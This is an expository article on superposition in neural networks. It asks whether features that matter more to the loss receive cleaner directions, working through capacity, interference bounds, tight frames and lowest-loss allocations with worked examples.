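# Do neural networks represent more important features more cleanly?

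## What makes a feature important, and what makes its representation clean?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers, its activations, and computes by transforming one list into the next. A list of $m$ numbers is a vector in a space of $m$ dimensions. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks often describe this vector as a sum of simpler parts, one for each *feature*. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", expressed as a number that is zero on most inputs. Feature $i$ has a value $x_i$ and a *feature direction* $W_i$, itself a vector of $m$ numbers, and the activation vector is

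$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i .$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that this format suits neural networks because the next layer can pick out a feature with a single dot product. The claim that real networks use this format is still a hypothesis. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes exceptions in language models, where some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

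The trouble starts when features outnumber dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, so if a network represents $n > m$ features, some pairs must overlap: their dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$ is not zero. The name for this state is *superposition*. Its cost appears when one reads a feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's own direction:

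$$W_i \cdot h = |W_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j .$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is *interference*, the error from overlap with other active features. Superposition can still be useful despite this error, because a high-dimensional space holds exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and sparse features (ones that are rarely active) rarely interfere with each other. A nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes some of the remaining interference.

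The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Let $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = -0.5$, so that the activation is the single number $h = x_1 - 0.5x_2$. Feature 1 looks more cleanly represented, but the obvious measures give different answers about how much.

### Importance: set in advance, counted, or measured afterwards

The importance of a feature is how much an error on it adds to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In some experiments the researcher simply writes it into the loss. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values through $m$ dimensions and reconstruct it, with the loss

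$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 ,$$

where $x'_i$ is the reconstructed value and $I_i$ the weight on feature $i$. In one set-up, with 20 features and five dimensions, the weights fell off as $0.7^i$ while every feature was active equally often. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, did something similar with a different task: their network had to compute a weighted sum of squared feature values, and a feature's coefficient in that sum was its importance.

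Other experiments use frequency, the probability $p_i$ that a feature is active, as the measure of importance. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) and *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) weight all errors equally and make some features rarer than others, often with frequencies that follow a power law, as word frequencies do. For sparse features, loss weight and frequency have the same effect on the loss when a network drops a feature altogether. Dropping feature $i$ raises the loss by roughly $I_i\,p_i$ times the mean squared value of the feature when active, so doubling either factor doubles the increase. But a more frequent feature also interferes with its neighbours more often, while a larger loss weight doesn't change how often the feature interferes, so a result about one kind of importance should be checked before it is applied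 to the other.

Researchers often measure importance in a large trained network by removing part of it and recording how much performance drops. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of a component, which may be a direction in activation space, as the gap in performance between the full network and the network with that component disabled. This gap depends heavily on how the component is disabled. Replacing its value deletes information, but the replacement can also pass false information to later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing. They compared replacement values on a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. For the median component, the constant that hurt performance least gave a gap 11.1% as large as the gap from setting the value to zero, and 33.0% as large as the gap from setting it to its average. The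 choice of method also changed the ranking of components, which matters more than the size of the gaps when asking whether more important features are represented more cleanly.

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, applied this kind of measurement to learned features. They ran 848,000 feature removals in a network that reconstructs 3D shapes and measured each feature's impact by the rise in reconstruction error. Low-impact features responded differently to partial removal than high-impact ones, and the researchers suggest that the network shifts interference onto the features whose loss does the least damage. That would be an *importance ordering*, in which more important features have cleaner representations.

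Evidence of this kind has a circularity problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw inferences from them. The two-feature example shows how this could happen here. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, that the loss weights them equally, and that the network reads each feature back by multiplying $h$ by $W_i$. The expected total squared error is 1.0625. Deleting feature 1 from the activation raises it to 1.8125, and deleting feature 2 raises it to 1.25. The increases are 0.75 and about 0.19, so feature 1 comes out four times as important as feature 2. The two matter equally by construction, and feature 1 scores higher only because its vector is longer. Removing a badly stored feature adds little error, so a plot of measured impact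 against cleanness will tend to slope upwards even if the task did not favour the clean features.

We can avoid this problem by measuring importance independently of the weights we are evaluating, using a loss weight fixed in advance, how often the feature occurs in the data, or perhaps a second, wider network that has more room for the feature.

### Four ways to measure cleanness

The simplest measure is the length $|W_i|$. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, it is near 1 for a feature that the network represents fully and near 0 for one that it drops. But length doesn't measure interference from neighbouring features, and a less clean feature can even have a longer vector. Liu and colleagues found that their most frequent features had vectors longer than 1 and the rarer ones had shorter vectors. Guo and colleagues found the opposite among the features their networks represented.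 The frequent ones had more room and less interference, but shorter vectors. Their explanation is that a readout with a lot of interference needs a negative offset to cut off the noise and a longer vector to make up for what the offset subtracts from the signal, so a cleaner feature needs a smaller offset and less extra length.

A second measure adds up how far the other features intrude on a feature's direction:

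$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2 ,$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one. A value of 0 means that the feature is orthogonal to all others. At 1 or above, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself does. Squaring throws away the sign of each overlap, although a ReLU can discard negative interference and let positive interference through. The sum also counts an overlap with a feature that is never active at the same time just as heavily as any other.

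*Capacity* combines the two. It is

$$C_i = \frac{|W_i|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2} = \frac{|W_i|^2}{|W_i|^2 + S_i},$$

where the sum in the first fraction includes $j = i$. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality. It runs from 0 to 1, and one can read it as the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself: 1 for a feature orthogonal to the rest, ½ for each of two equal and opposite vectors. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities of all features add up to at most $m$, which makes capacity a budget. They also gave it a statistical meaning. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $C_i$ is the squared correlation between the true value $x_i$ and the readout $W_i \cdot h$.

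Capacity also has limitations. A vector of length 0.01 with no neighbours has capacity 1, even though the feature barely registers in the activations. Measuring capacity also requires knowing what the features are. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) does not treat it as a conclusive measure of feature quality because the relevant features of a real task are usually unknown.

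The last measure asks directly how well a decoder, any rule for computing feature values from $h$, gets the feature back. Shi and colleagues use the share of the feature's variance that the decoder recovers,

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - \hat x_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)},$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the decoder's estimate. A perfect decoder scores 1 and a constant guess at the average scores 0. This is closest to what "clean" ought to mean, but it describes a representation and a decoder together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related line between a feature that is linearly represented in the activations and one that is linearly accessible from them. A later layer may also make good use of a feature without ever reconstructing its value, in which case $R_i^2$ sets too strict a test.

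The table shows the scores for the two-feature example. For the ReLU row, we assume that each feature is independently 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and that the decoder computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for feature 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2h)$ for feature 2.

| Measure | Feature 1 ($W_1 = 1$) | Feature 2 ($W_2 = -0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cosine similarity with the other feature | −1 | −1 |
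| Summed squared overlap $S_i$ | 0.25 | 1 |
| Capacity $C_i$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance recovered, best linear decoder | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance recovered, ReLU decoder | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The fourfold difference in capacity almost disappears under the ReLU decoder, which makes errors only when both features are active at once. If the features are on-off, an unrestricted decoder could recover both perfectly, because the four possible inputs give $h$ four different values (0, 1, −0.5 and 0.5). Important features can therefore have cleaner *directions* without the network losing much information about the others.

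### Overlap is symmetric

The cosine row shows that features 1 and 2 overlap each other equally. This symmetry holds for any two features in any network, because $W_i \cdot W_j = W_j \cdot W_i$. Turning an important feature away from an unimportant one therefore separates both from each other by the same angle. If two features share a dimension and have equal lengths, their capacities must be equal.

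The values 0.8 and 0.2 differ because the two vectors differ in length. The overlap is $-0.5$ for both features, but it is compared with a signal of $|W_1|^2 = 1$ for feature 1 and $|W_2|^2 = 0.25$ for feature 2. So $C_1 = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$ and $C_2 = 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.2$. A measure that ignores length gives both features the same score, ½ in the case of the leverage score. Guo and colleagues use this score, which scales every vector to length one before computing how much of the space each feature occupies.

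With three or more features, a second possibility is that they have unequal sets of neighbours. Take three unit vectors in a plane. If they are spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart, each has capacity ⅔. If one has an axis to itself and the other two point in opposite directions along the other axis, the capacities are 1, ½ and ½. The total is 2 in both cases. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) uses its own measure of entanglement to make the same point, that a layout which disentangles one feature leaves the others more entangled.

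So an ordering in the geometry has to come from unequal lengths or unequal neighbours, but an ordering in recovered variance can arise without either. Suppose two features have equal and opposite vectors, $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = -1$, and feature 1 is on for 10% of inputs and feature 2 for 1%. The matching ReLU decoder (Shi and colleagues work through the case of equal frequencies) misses both features when they coincide, which happens on 0.1% of inputs if they are independent. This leaves about 1% of feature 1's variance unrecovered and about 10% of feature 2's. The frequent feature is recovered far more cleanly, although the geometry is the same for both. Anyone who measures only decoding accuracy could mistake this for evidence that the frequent feature has a better direction.

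### Where an ordering could come from

The loss is one possible explanation for why some features are represented more cleanly than others. If it penalizes errors on some features more heavily, the arrangement with the lowest loss may give those features longer vectors or fewer neighboring vectors. The order of features by cleanness should then follow their weights in the loss and their frequencies, so swapping the importance of two features and retraining should swap their places in that order. The random starting point should make little difference as long as training gets close to the lowest loss. Among features of equal importance, none should be consistently cleaner than the rest.

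The link between importance and cleanness may also come from the course of training. An error on an important feature produces a larger correction at each step, so the feature's vector may grow early, while there is still open space, and later features have to fit around it. This early advantage could last, because Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent, the training procedure, has trouble moving between geometric arrangements and often ends in one that is not the best. If so, delaying a feature's appearance in the training data should make its representation less clean even when its importance is unchanged. Among features of similar importance, which ones are represented most cleanly should also vary with the network's random starting point.

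The third is the geometry of packing. Some numbers of vectors cannot divide a space evenly, or can do so only in a worse arrangement. In the triangular bipyramid, one of the shapes that Elhage and colleagues discuss, five directions in three dimensions split into three with capacity ⅔ and two with capacity ½. This can happen even when all five features are equally important and equally frequent. Geometry predicts inequality that depends on $n$ and $m$, but not which feature gets which direction, because relabelling the directions leaves every overlap unchanged. If packing were the only cause, important features would get the cleaner directions no more often than by chance.

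## Can geometry alone favour some features over others?

To judge whether important features get cleaner directions more often than chance would give them, we need to know what chance gives. Suppose that every feature gets a vector of length one, pointing in a random direction. Compare one of these vectors, $W_j$, with a set of $m$ perpendicular axes. Its squared overlaps with the axes add up to its squared length, which is 1, and no axis is special, so each squared overlap averages $1/m$. Since we are free to choose $W_i$ as one of the axes,

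$$\mathbb{E}\big[(W_i \cdot W_j)^2\big] = \frac{1}{m}.$$

Nothing about the features enters this calculation. With 100 dimensions the average squared overlap is 0.01, for common and rare features alike.

Random features still vary in how cleanly they are represented. With $n = 1000$ and $m = 100$, the summed squared overlap $S_i$ averages 9.99 with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so roughly 95% of features fall between 9.1 and 10.9. This variation is unrelated to importance. The rank correlation between importance and $S_i$ across the 1,000 features averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.05 in a trained network would be little evidence that the two are related.

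### How much better than random can directions be?

Communications engineers met this problem before neural network researchers did. According to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009), Welch wanted sets of signals that could share a channel with little interference, and he proved lower limits on how small their largest overlap could be. The simplest of these limits, now called the Welch bound, says that for $n > m$ unit vectors

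$$\max_{i \neq j} |W_i \cdot W_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} .$$

For 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the square of the right-hand side is about 0.0090. Random vectors average 0.0100.

The bound follows from a limit on the total. Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, give a proof that takes one line. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and let $\|\cdot\|^2$ stand for the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Then

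$$0 \;\leq\; \Big\| WW^\top - \frac{n}{m} I \Big\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2 - \frac{n^2}{m}.$$

The double sum is therefore at least $n^2/m$, or 10,000 in the example. The vectors' overlaps with themselves account for 1,000 of that, which leaves at least 9,000 for the overlaps between different features. Random directions give 9,990 on average, so a perfect arrangement has about 10% less interference than a random one. In general the reduction is $(m-1)/(n-1)$, which is about half when there are twice as many features as dimensions and about 1% when there are a hundred times as many.

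A better readout narrows even this gap. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, gave each feature its own best linear readout instead of a dot product with its own direction. For random vectors in seven sizes, with between 4.5 and 85.3 times as many features as dimensions, the average squared interference was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum. Average interference close to the Welch bound therefore does not show that training arranged a network's features well.

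Careful arrangement reduces overlap much more for the worst pairs. If the vectors in the example were random, the largest overlap among their 499,500 pairs would be around 0.45, while the lower bound is 0.095. An equiangular tight frame reaches the bound by making all pairwise overlaps equal in size, but such frames exist only for some combinations of $n$ and $m$. Liu and colleagues note that $n$ can be at most $m(m+1)/2$, which is 5,050 here. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter condition, that one divided by the overlap must be an odd integer unless $n$ is $m+1$ or $2m$. In the example it would be $\sqrt{111} \approx 10.5$, so no equiangular tight frame of 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions exists.

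### The lowest total overlap is shared equally

The minimum total is easier to reach than equal pairwise overlaps. The proof above gives equality exactly when $WW^\top = (n/m)I$, and a set of unit vectors with this property is a unit-norm *tight frame*. The theorem of Benedetto and Fickus, which *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (2014) states for real vectors, implies that these frames exist for every $n \geq m$. In a tight frame,

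$$\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2 = W_i^\top \big(WW^\top\big) W_i = \frac{n}{m}$$

for every feature $i$. The sum is 10 for each of the 1,000 features in the example, counting the vector's overlap with itself, so $S_i$ is 9 and capacity is 0.1 throughout. The best arrangement by this standard contains no ordering of any kind, and it even removes the differences that luck produces among random vectors.

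By the same theorem, every local minimum of the total squared overlap is also a global minimum. If training only reduced the total squared overlap of unit vectors, it could not settle into an unequal local minimum.

Features with equal sums can still be treated unequally. Borobia and colleagues point out that several copies of the same set of perpendicular axes also form a tight frame. With ten copies of 100 axes, every feature has $S_i = 9$, but it also has nine exact duplicates, and no readout can distinguish which of the ten is active. An important feature could also overlap mainly with rare features and suffer less interference than its $S_i$ suggests, so the choice of neighbours could favour important features even when all the sums are equal.

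Unequal vector lengths can also favour some features over others. If the vectors satisfy $WW^\top = A I$ for some number $A$ but have different lengths, the capacity of feature $i$ is $|W_i|^2/A$, so capacity is proportional to squared length. The equality result therefore applies to the vectors' directions once their lengths are fixed.

### What a dedicated dimension costs

Suppose now that we want to favour some features, and give $k$ of them a dimension each. The other $n-k$ features have to fit into the remaining $m-k$ dimensions. The best they can do is to form a tight frame there, which gives each of them a summed squared overlap of

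$$S_i = \frac{n-k}{m-k} - 1 = \frac{n-m}{m-k}.$$

The table works this out for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions.

| Dedicated dimensions | $S_i$ of each other feature | Capacity of each other feature | Total squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.100 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 9.09 | 0.099 | 9,082 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.091 | 9,900 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.053 | 17,100 |
| 90 | 90 | 0.011 | 81,900 |
| Random directions | 9.99 on average | about 0.091 | 9,990 on average |

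Giving a few features their own dimensions adds little interference to the rest. One favoured feature goes from $S_i = 9$ to no interference, while each of the other 999 gets about 1% more. With ten dedicated dimensions, the remaining 990 features are about as crowded as they would be with random directions. So a network could keep its ten most important features free of interference, and someone who looked only at the average overlap of the others would see nothing unusual. Interference then rises quickly, and fifty dedicated dimensions double it for the remaining 950 features.

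None of this would show up in the total capacity, which is exactly 100 in every row except the last. This is because a set of vectors uses all the available capacity whenever it splits into perpendicular blocks with a tight frame inside each, as Shi and colleagues explain.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the weights. If the loss were a weighted sum of the $S_i$, the first dedicated dimension would remove 9 units of interference from one feature and add about 91 units across the others. To lower the loss, the favoured feature would need about ten times the weight of each other feature. The fiftieth feature given its own dimension would need 19 times the weight. In both cases the required ratio is the number of other features per remaining dimension, so favouring a feature is harder to justify in a more crowded space.

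Without unequal weights, a dedicated dimension is also unstable. Mixon and colleagues show that splits of this kind are critical points of the total squared overlap, where the slope is zero, but not minima. If one of the 999 crowded vectors tilts through a small angle $\theta$ towards the dedicated axis, its squared overlap with the favoured feature rises by about $\theta^2$, while its squared overlap with its crowded neighbours falls by about $9.09\,\theta^2$. The total falls, so pressure to reduce it would push other features into the dedicated dimension unless something else kept them out.

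### Unequal places for identical features

So far, the geometry has favoured representing all features equally cleanly. This result depends on counting positive and negative overlaps alike, but a ReLU discards negative interference. If only one feature is active and the readout has no offset, only positive overlaps cause errors.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, varying how sparse the features were. Within each network, every feature had the same loss weight and the same frequency, yet features could still have different capacities. These capacities clustered at a few fractions, including ¾, ⅔, ½ and ⅖.

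The triangular bipyramid shows how this happens. Three of its five vectors form an equilateral triangle around the equator of a sphere, and each has an $S_i$ of ½ and a capacity of ⅔. The other two point to the north and south poles, and each has an $S_i$ of 1 and a capacity of ½. An even division would have given all five a capacity of ⅗.

The even division has a lower total squared overlap than the bipyramid, 3.33 against 3.5, but it always has some positive overlaps, which the bipyramid avoids. Vectors without positive overlaps fall into mutually perpendicular groups, and each group can hold at most one more vector than it has dimensions. To fit five vectors into three dimensions, two groups must each hold one extra vector, so at least one group must be an opposite pair on a single axis. Both members of that pair have capacity ½. The other three vectors lie in a plane, and for all of them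 to have capacity ½, each pair would have to be 135 degrees apart. This is impossible because the three angles would add up to 405 degrees, and a circle has only 360. Any arrangement of five unit vectors in three dimensions that avoids positive overlaps must therefore give some features more capacity than others.

Other shapes have unequal places too. In a pentagonal bipyramid, which holds seven features in three dimensions, the five equatorial features have capacity ⅖ and the two polar ones have ½, so the poles are the better places, unlike in the triangular bipyramid. In an octahedron, by contrast, all six features have capacity ½.

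Elhage and colleagues compare these arrangements to the Thomson problem of how identical electric charges settle on a sphere. Schwartz (2010), in *The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem*, proved with computer assistance that the triangular bipyramid is the unique lowest-energy arrangement of five charges. In this arrangement, identical charges occupy two different kinds of position. The best arrangement also depends on how repulsion changes with distance. In Schwartz's numerical experiments, a square-based pyramid had lower energy when the energy between two charges fell off faster than about the 15th power of distance. Schwartz (2023), in *Divide and Conquer*, later proved the 1977 conjecture that the best arrangement switches in this way.

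The choice of loss can also lead a network to learn some features better than others. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), networks trained on squared error learned half of 100 features perfectly and ignored the other half. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, learned all 100 about equally well. A large difference in how well a network learns two features is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they differ in importance.

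It is uncertain how much of this carries over to larger networks. At most $2m$ vectors in $m$ dimensions can avoid positive overlaps, so 1,000 features in 100 dimensions must have some, and the argument that the bipyramid's features must be represented unequally doesn't apply to them. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model. Shi and colleagues report that a network with a quadratic task tends to form one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small shapes.

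Even when some positions are better than others, identical features are assigned to them by chance. Suppose we had labelled two of the five features in a triangular bipyramid "important" before training, without changing how the network was trained. Both would land in the better, equatorial positions three times out of ten. A single small network can therefore easily appear to represent important features more cleanly when importance has no effect.

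### Controls for an empirical study

One control replaces the trained directions with random ones and keeps the lengths. Suppose 500 features have vectors of length 1.2 and another 500 have vectors of length 0.8, all pointing in random directions in 100 dimensions. The long vectors have capacities of about 0.12 and the short ones about 0.06. If the important features have the long vectors, a plot of capacity against importance will show a strong ordering even though the directions are random. Only an ordering stronger than the one in this control is evidence that training gave important features better directions. Borobia and colleagues found the effect of length large enough to mislead. Shrinking a few vectors in a random set, without turning any of them, changed their measure of uneven crowding by more than the gap between their random controls and directions estimated from trained language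 models.

The other control leaves the trained vectors unchanged and shuffles the importance labels. This preserves every length and overlap, including any differences in crowding that packing has created. If the real labels match cleanness no better than the shuffled ones, the network has clean and crowded features but no importance ordering. Shuffling only among features of similar length tests the directions separately from the lengths. In small toy networks, the comparison also needs many random starting points, because a single network has too few features and positions to allow many different shuffles.

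In language models, researchers have to estimate feature directions before they can measure them. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of directions at a time. The autoencoder itself might produce uneven crowding. Borobia and colleagues tested this with autoencoders that EleutherAI, a research group, had trained in the same way on a small language model and on a copy with random weights. For the random copy, average interference under the best linear readout was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 times the minimum. It was higher for the trained model in all ten layers they compared, so the additional unevenness came from what the model had learned. Their comparison did not include importance, so it does not show whether more important features had cleaner directions.

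## Does the lowest-loss solution favour important features?

Geometry alone does not match clean directions to important features, but a loss with unequal weights can. The simplest network to study stores the features in $h$, reads each one back by a dot product with its own vector, and has no ReLU. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, its loss, as Elhage and colleagues write it, is proportional to

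$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(1-|W_i|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 .$$

The first sum, the feature benefit term, penalizes signal that the network fails to pass on. A feature adds nothing to this sum when its vector has length 1. The second sum is interference. When feature $i$ is active, it adds an error of size $W_i \cdot W_j$ to the readout of feature $j$, and the loss weights that error by the importance of $j$.

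Every pair of features appears twice in the interference sum, once with each feature's weight, so we can rewrite it as

$$\sum_{i<j} (I_i + I_j)\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 .$$

An overlap between two features adds a loss equal to the squared overlap times the sum of their importances. With four features of importance 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, a squared overlap of 0.1 adds 0.6 between the top two, 0.45 between the most and least important, and 0.15 between the bottom two. Because overlap is symmetric, an important feature's own error counts in full even when the other feature is unimportant. An overlap of a given size therefore adds the least loss when both features are unimportant.

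Frequency has the same effect in this network. For sparse features of similar size when active, the penalty for overlap between features $i$ and $j$ becomes $I_i p_j + I_j p_i$, which is proportional to $p_i + p_j$ if the loss weights are equal.

### A linear network keeps the top $m$ features

The pairwise charge suggests crowding the unimportant features together. The linear network goes further and drops them, and two features in one dimension show why. Let $W_1 = \cos\theta$ and $W_2 = \sin\theta$ (a total squared length of 1 turns out to be best). The loss simplifies to

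$$L = I_1 \sin^2\theta + I_2 \cos^2\theta .$$

If feature 1 has weight 4 and feature 2 has weight 1, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of 1, dropping feature 1 gives a loss of 4, and splitting the dimension equally gives a loss of 2.5. The loss from any way of sharing the dimension is a weighted average of the losses from the two all-or-nothing choices, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

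The same reasoning works for any size. The network compresses $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, so it loses at least $n-m$ directions in the space of feature values. Each lost direction adds a weighted average of the importances to the loss, and the total is smallest when the lost directions are those of the $n-m$ least important features. The loss is therefore at least the sum of the $n-m$ smallest importances, and a network that stores the $m$ most important features at right angles reaches this limit. This is an extreme importance ordering, with capacity 1 for the top $m$ features and 0 for the rest, and it doesn't depend on how sparse the features are.

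When all features are equally important, a linear network can reach the same lowest loss whether it drops some features or makes them all share space. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, measure how much a network reduces the loss compared with one that stores nothing. In the linear case, this reduction is proportional to $\sum_e (2\lambda_e - \lambda_e^2)$, where the $\lambda_e$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. At most $m$ eigenvalues are nonzero and each contributes at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed $m$ however the vectors overlap. Storing $m$ features and dropping the rest reaches this maximum, as does a tight frame that gives every feature a squared length of $m/n$. Any difference in importance between the features makes these two losses unequal.

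With a nonlinear readout, a network can lower its loss by letting features overlap. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner raised each readout to an odd power $q$ and proved that, for sufficiently many, very sparse and equally important features, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to $m^q$ instead of $m$. With $m = 10$ dimensions and a cubic readout, that is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, up to constants. Keeping only the $m$ most important features is then no longer the best solution, and the question becomes how the network should divide its dimensions among the features it keeps.

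### Swapping two features

With a ReLU, the charge for sharing keeps the factor $I_i + I_j$ in the simplest arrangement, two unit vectors pointing in opposite directions. This pair fails only when both features are active, and then both readouts are off by the smaller of the two values. For independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1 when active, the expected loss is

$$\frac{p_i\,p_j\,(I_i + I_j)}{6}.$$

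Suppose a network has to fit three equally frequent features into two dimensions and stores all of them at full length. If two of them share an axis, they should be the two with the lowest loss weights, so the most important feature has its own axis.

With four features on two axes, loss weights no longer affect which features should share an axis, because the total loss is proportional to $I_1 + I_2 + I_3 + I_4$ for every pairing. Frequencies still matter, though. For features active on 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% of inputs, with equal loss weights, the sum of the products $p_i p_j$ is 0.0052 if the two most frequent features share an axis and 0.0020 if the most frequent shares with the rarest. The lowest-loss pairing therefore puts the most frequent feature with the rarest, although all four features have the same capacity of ½.

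For loss weights, we can prove something that holds for any readout. Suppose that the features are independent and identical except for their weights, and that the architecture treats them all alike. Let $E_i$ be the mean squared error on feature $i$. If we exchange the vectors and offsets of features $i$ and $j$, we also exchange their errors, and the loss changes by

$$(I_i - I_j)(E_j - E_i).$$

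At the lowest possible loss this change cannot be negative, so $I_i > I_j$ implies $E_i \leq E_j$, meaning that a feature with a higher loss weight never has a larger error. The five places in the triangular bipyramid are not all alike, so if training found the lowest loss, even a tiny difference in weight would determine which features get the places with less error.

The argument allows features of different importance to have equal errors, and it concerns errors rather than directions. It also fails when a feature's importance depends on how often it occurs, because swapping the vectors of a common and a rare feature changes how much interference every neighbouring feature receives.

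The best available theory for frequency is an approximation by Guo and colleagues, who treat interference in a large ReLU network as random noise and start from the solution for equally frequent features. When one feature is slightly more frequent than average, the lowest-loss solution gives it more of the space. This reduces the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared deviations in frequency, so the reduction is small when frequencies are nearly equal. A version of the theory that treats all stored features alike predicts no reduction, but Guo and colleagues measured lower losses in networks trained on unequal frequencies. Unequal treatment therefore appears to account for the improvement.

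The same theory explains when a ReLU network should drop features. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while storing it adds loss from interference, which shrinks as the network gets wider. The two losses are similar at a width of order $\bar E \log(n/\bar E)$, where $\bar E$ is the average number of active features. Narrower networks reach a lower loss by leaving some features out.

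### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues proposed a more general way to work out who gets what. They first fix the capacities $C_1, \dots, C_n$ and choose everything else about the vectors to make the loss as low as possible. This leaves a loss that depends only on the capacities, which they then minimise:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_n} L(C_1,\dots,C_n) \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \leq C_i \leq 1, \quad \sum_i C_i \leq m .$$

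If extra capacity never raises the loss, the best solution spends the whole budget and the capacities add up to $m$.

The marginal value of capacity for feature $i$ is $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, the rate at which the loss falls as $C_i$ grows. If two features have capacities strictly between 0 and 1 but different marginal values, moving a little capacity from the feature with the lower value to the one with the higher value would reduce the loss. At the minimum, all such features must therefore have the same marginal value.

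A feature's marginal value can differ from this common value only when its capacity is at a limit, $C_i = 0$ or $C_i = 1$. The network gives a feature its own dimension if its marginal value is still at or above the common value at $C_i = 1$, since the feature can't use any more capacity. The network ignores the feature if its marginal value is at or below the common value at $C_i = 0$, and otherwise makes it share dimensions with other features.

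Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each added unit of capacity lowers the loss less than the one before. With increasing returns, moving capacity to whichever feature already has more keeps lowering the loss, until every feature has either a whole dimension or none. This argument doesn't depend on the formula for capacity, so it also holds for other definitions, as long as more capacity never raises the loss and each allocation within the limits can be achieved by some set of vectors.

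*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies similar reasoning to single neurons. In its model, isolating feature $i$ with a signal-to-interference ratio $s_i$ contributes $w_i \log(1+s_i)$ to the objective, where $w_i$ is the feature's importance, and the sum of the $s_i$ has a limit proportional to the number of neurons. With importances 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and a limit of 4, the best ratios are 3, 1, 0 and 0. More important features are again isolated more cleanly, and those below a cutoff are not isolated at all. The paper derives the logarithm by treating the neuron most aligned with a feature as an estimate of that feature's value with Gaussian noise, but it assumes that importance follows a power law. A feature can also have a clean direction in activation space without being isolated in any one neuron.

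### A model with an exact answer

To get actual capacities, Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem for their sum-of-squares network, whose target is $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$. Its output is $|h|^2 + b$, with an adjustable offset $b$. Importance here is the coefficient $v_i$, not a loss weight. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and the expected squared error is

$$(k-1)\sum_i \big(|W_i|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 .$$

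Here $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for sparse features. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and uniform around zero when active, $k = 9/(5p)$.

The formula again has a benefit term and an interference term, but interference now costs the same for every pair. Importance acts through length instead. An important feature has a larger target length, and a longer vector makes a larger overlap at any given angle, so capacity is worth more to that feature. Written in terms of capacity, the marginal value is $2|W_i|^4/C_i^2$, which means that all sharing features must have the same ratio $\lambda = |W_i|^2/C_i$. Solving for the capacities when $k > 3$ gives

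$$C_i = \frac{1}{k-3}\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{\lambda} - 2\right),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The multiplier $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $m$. Features with $v_i \geq \lambda$ get a dedicated dimension, and the network ignores those with $v_i \leq 2\lambda/(k-1)$.

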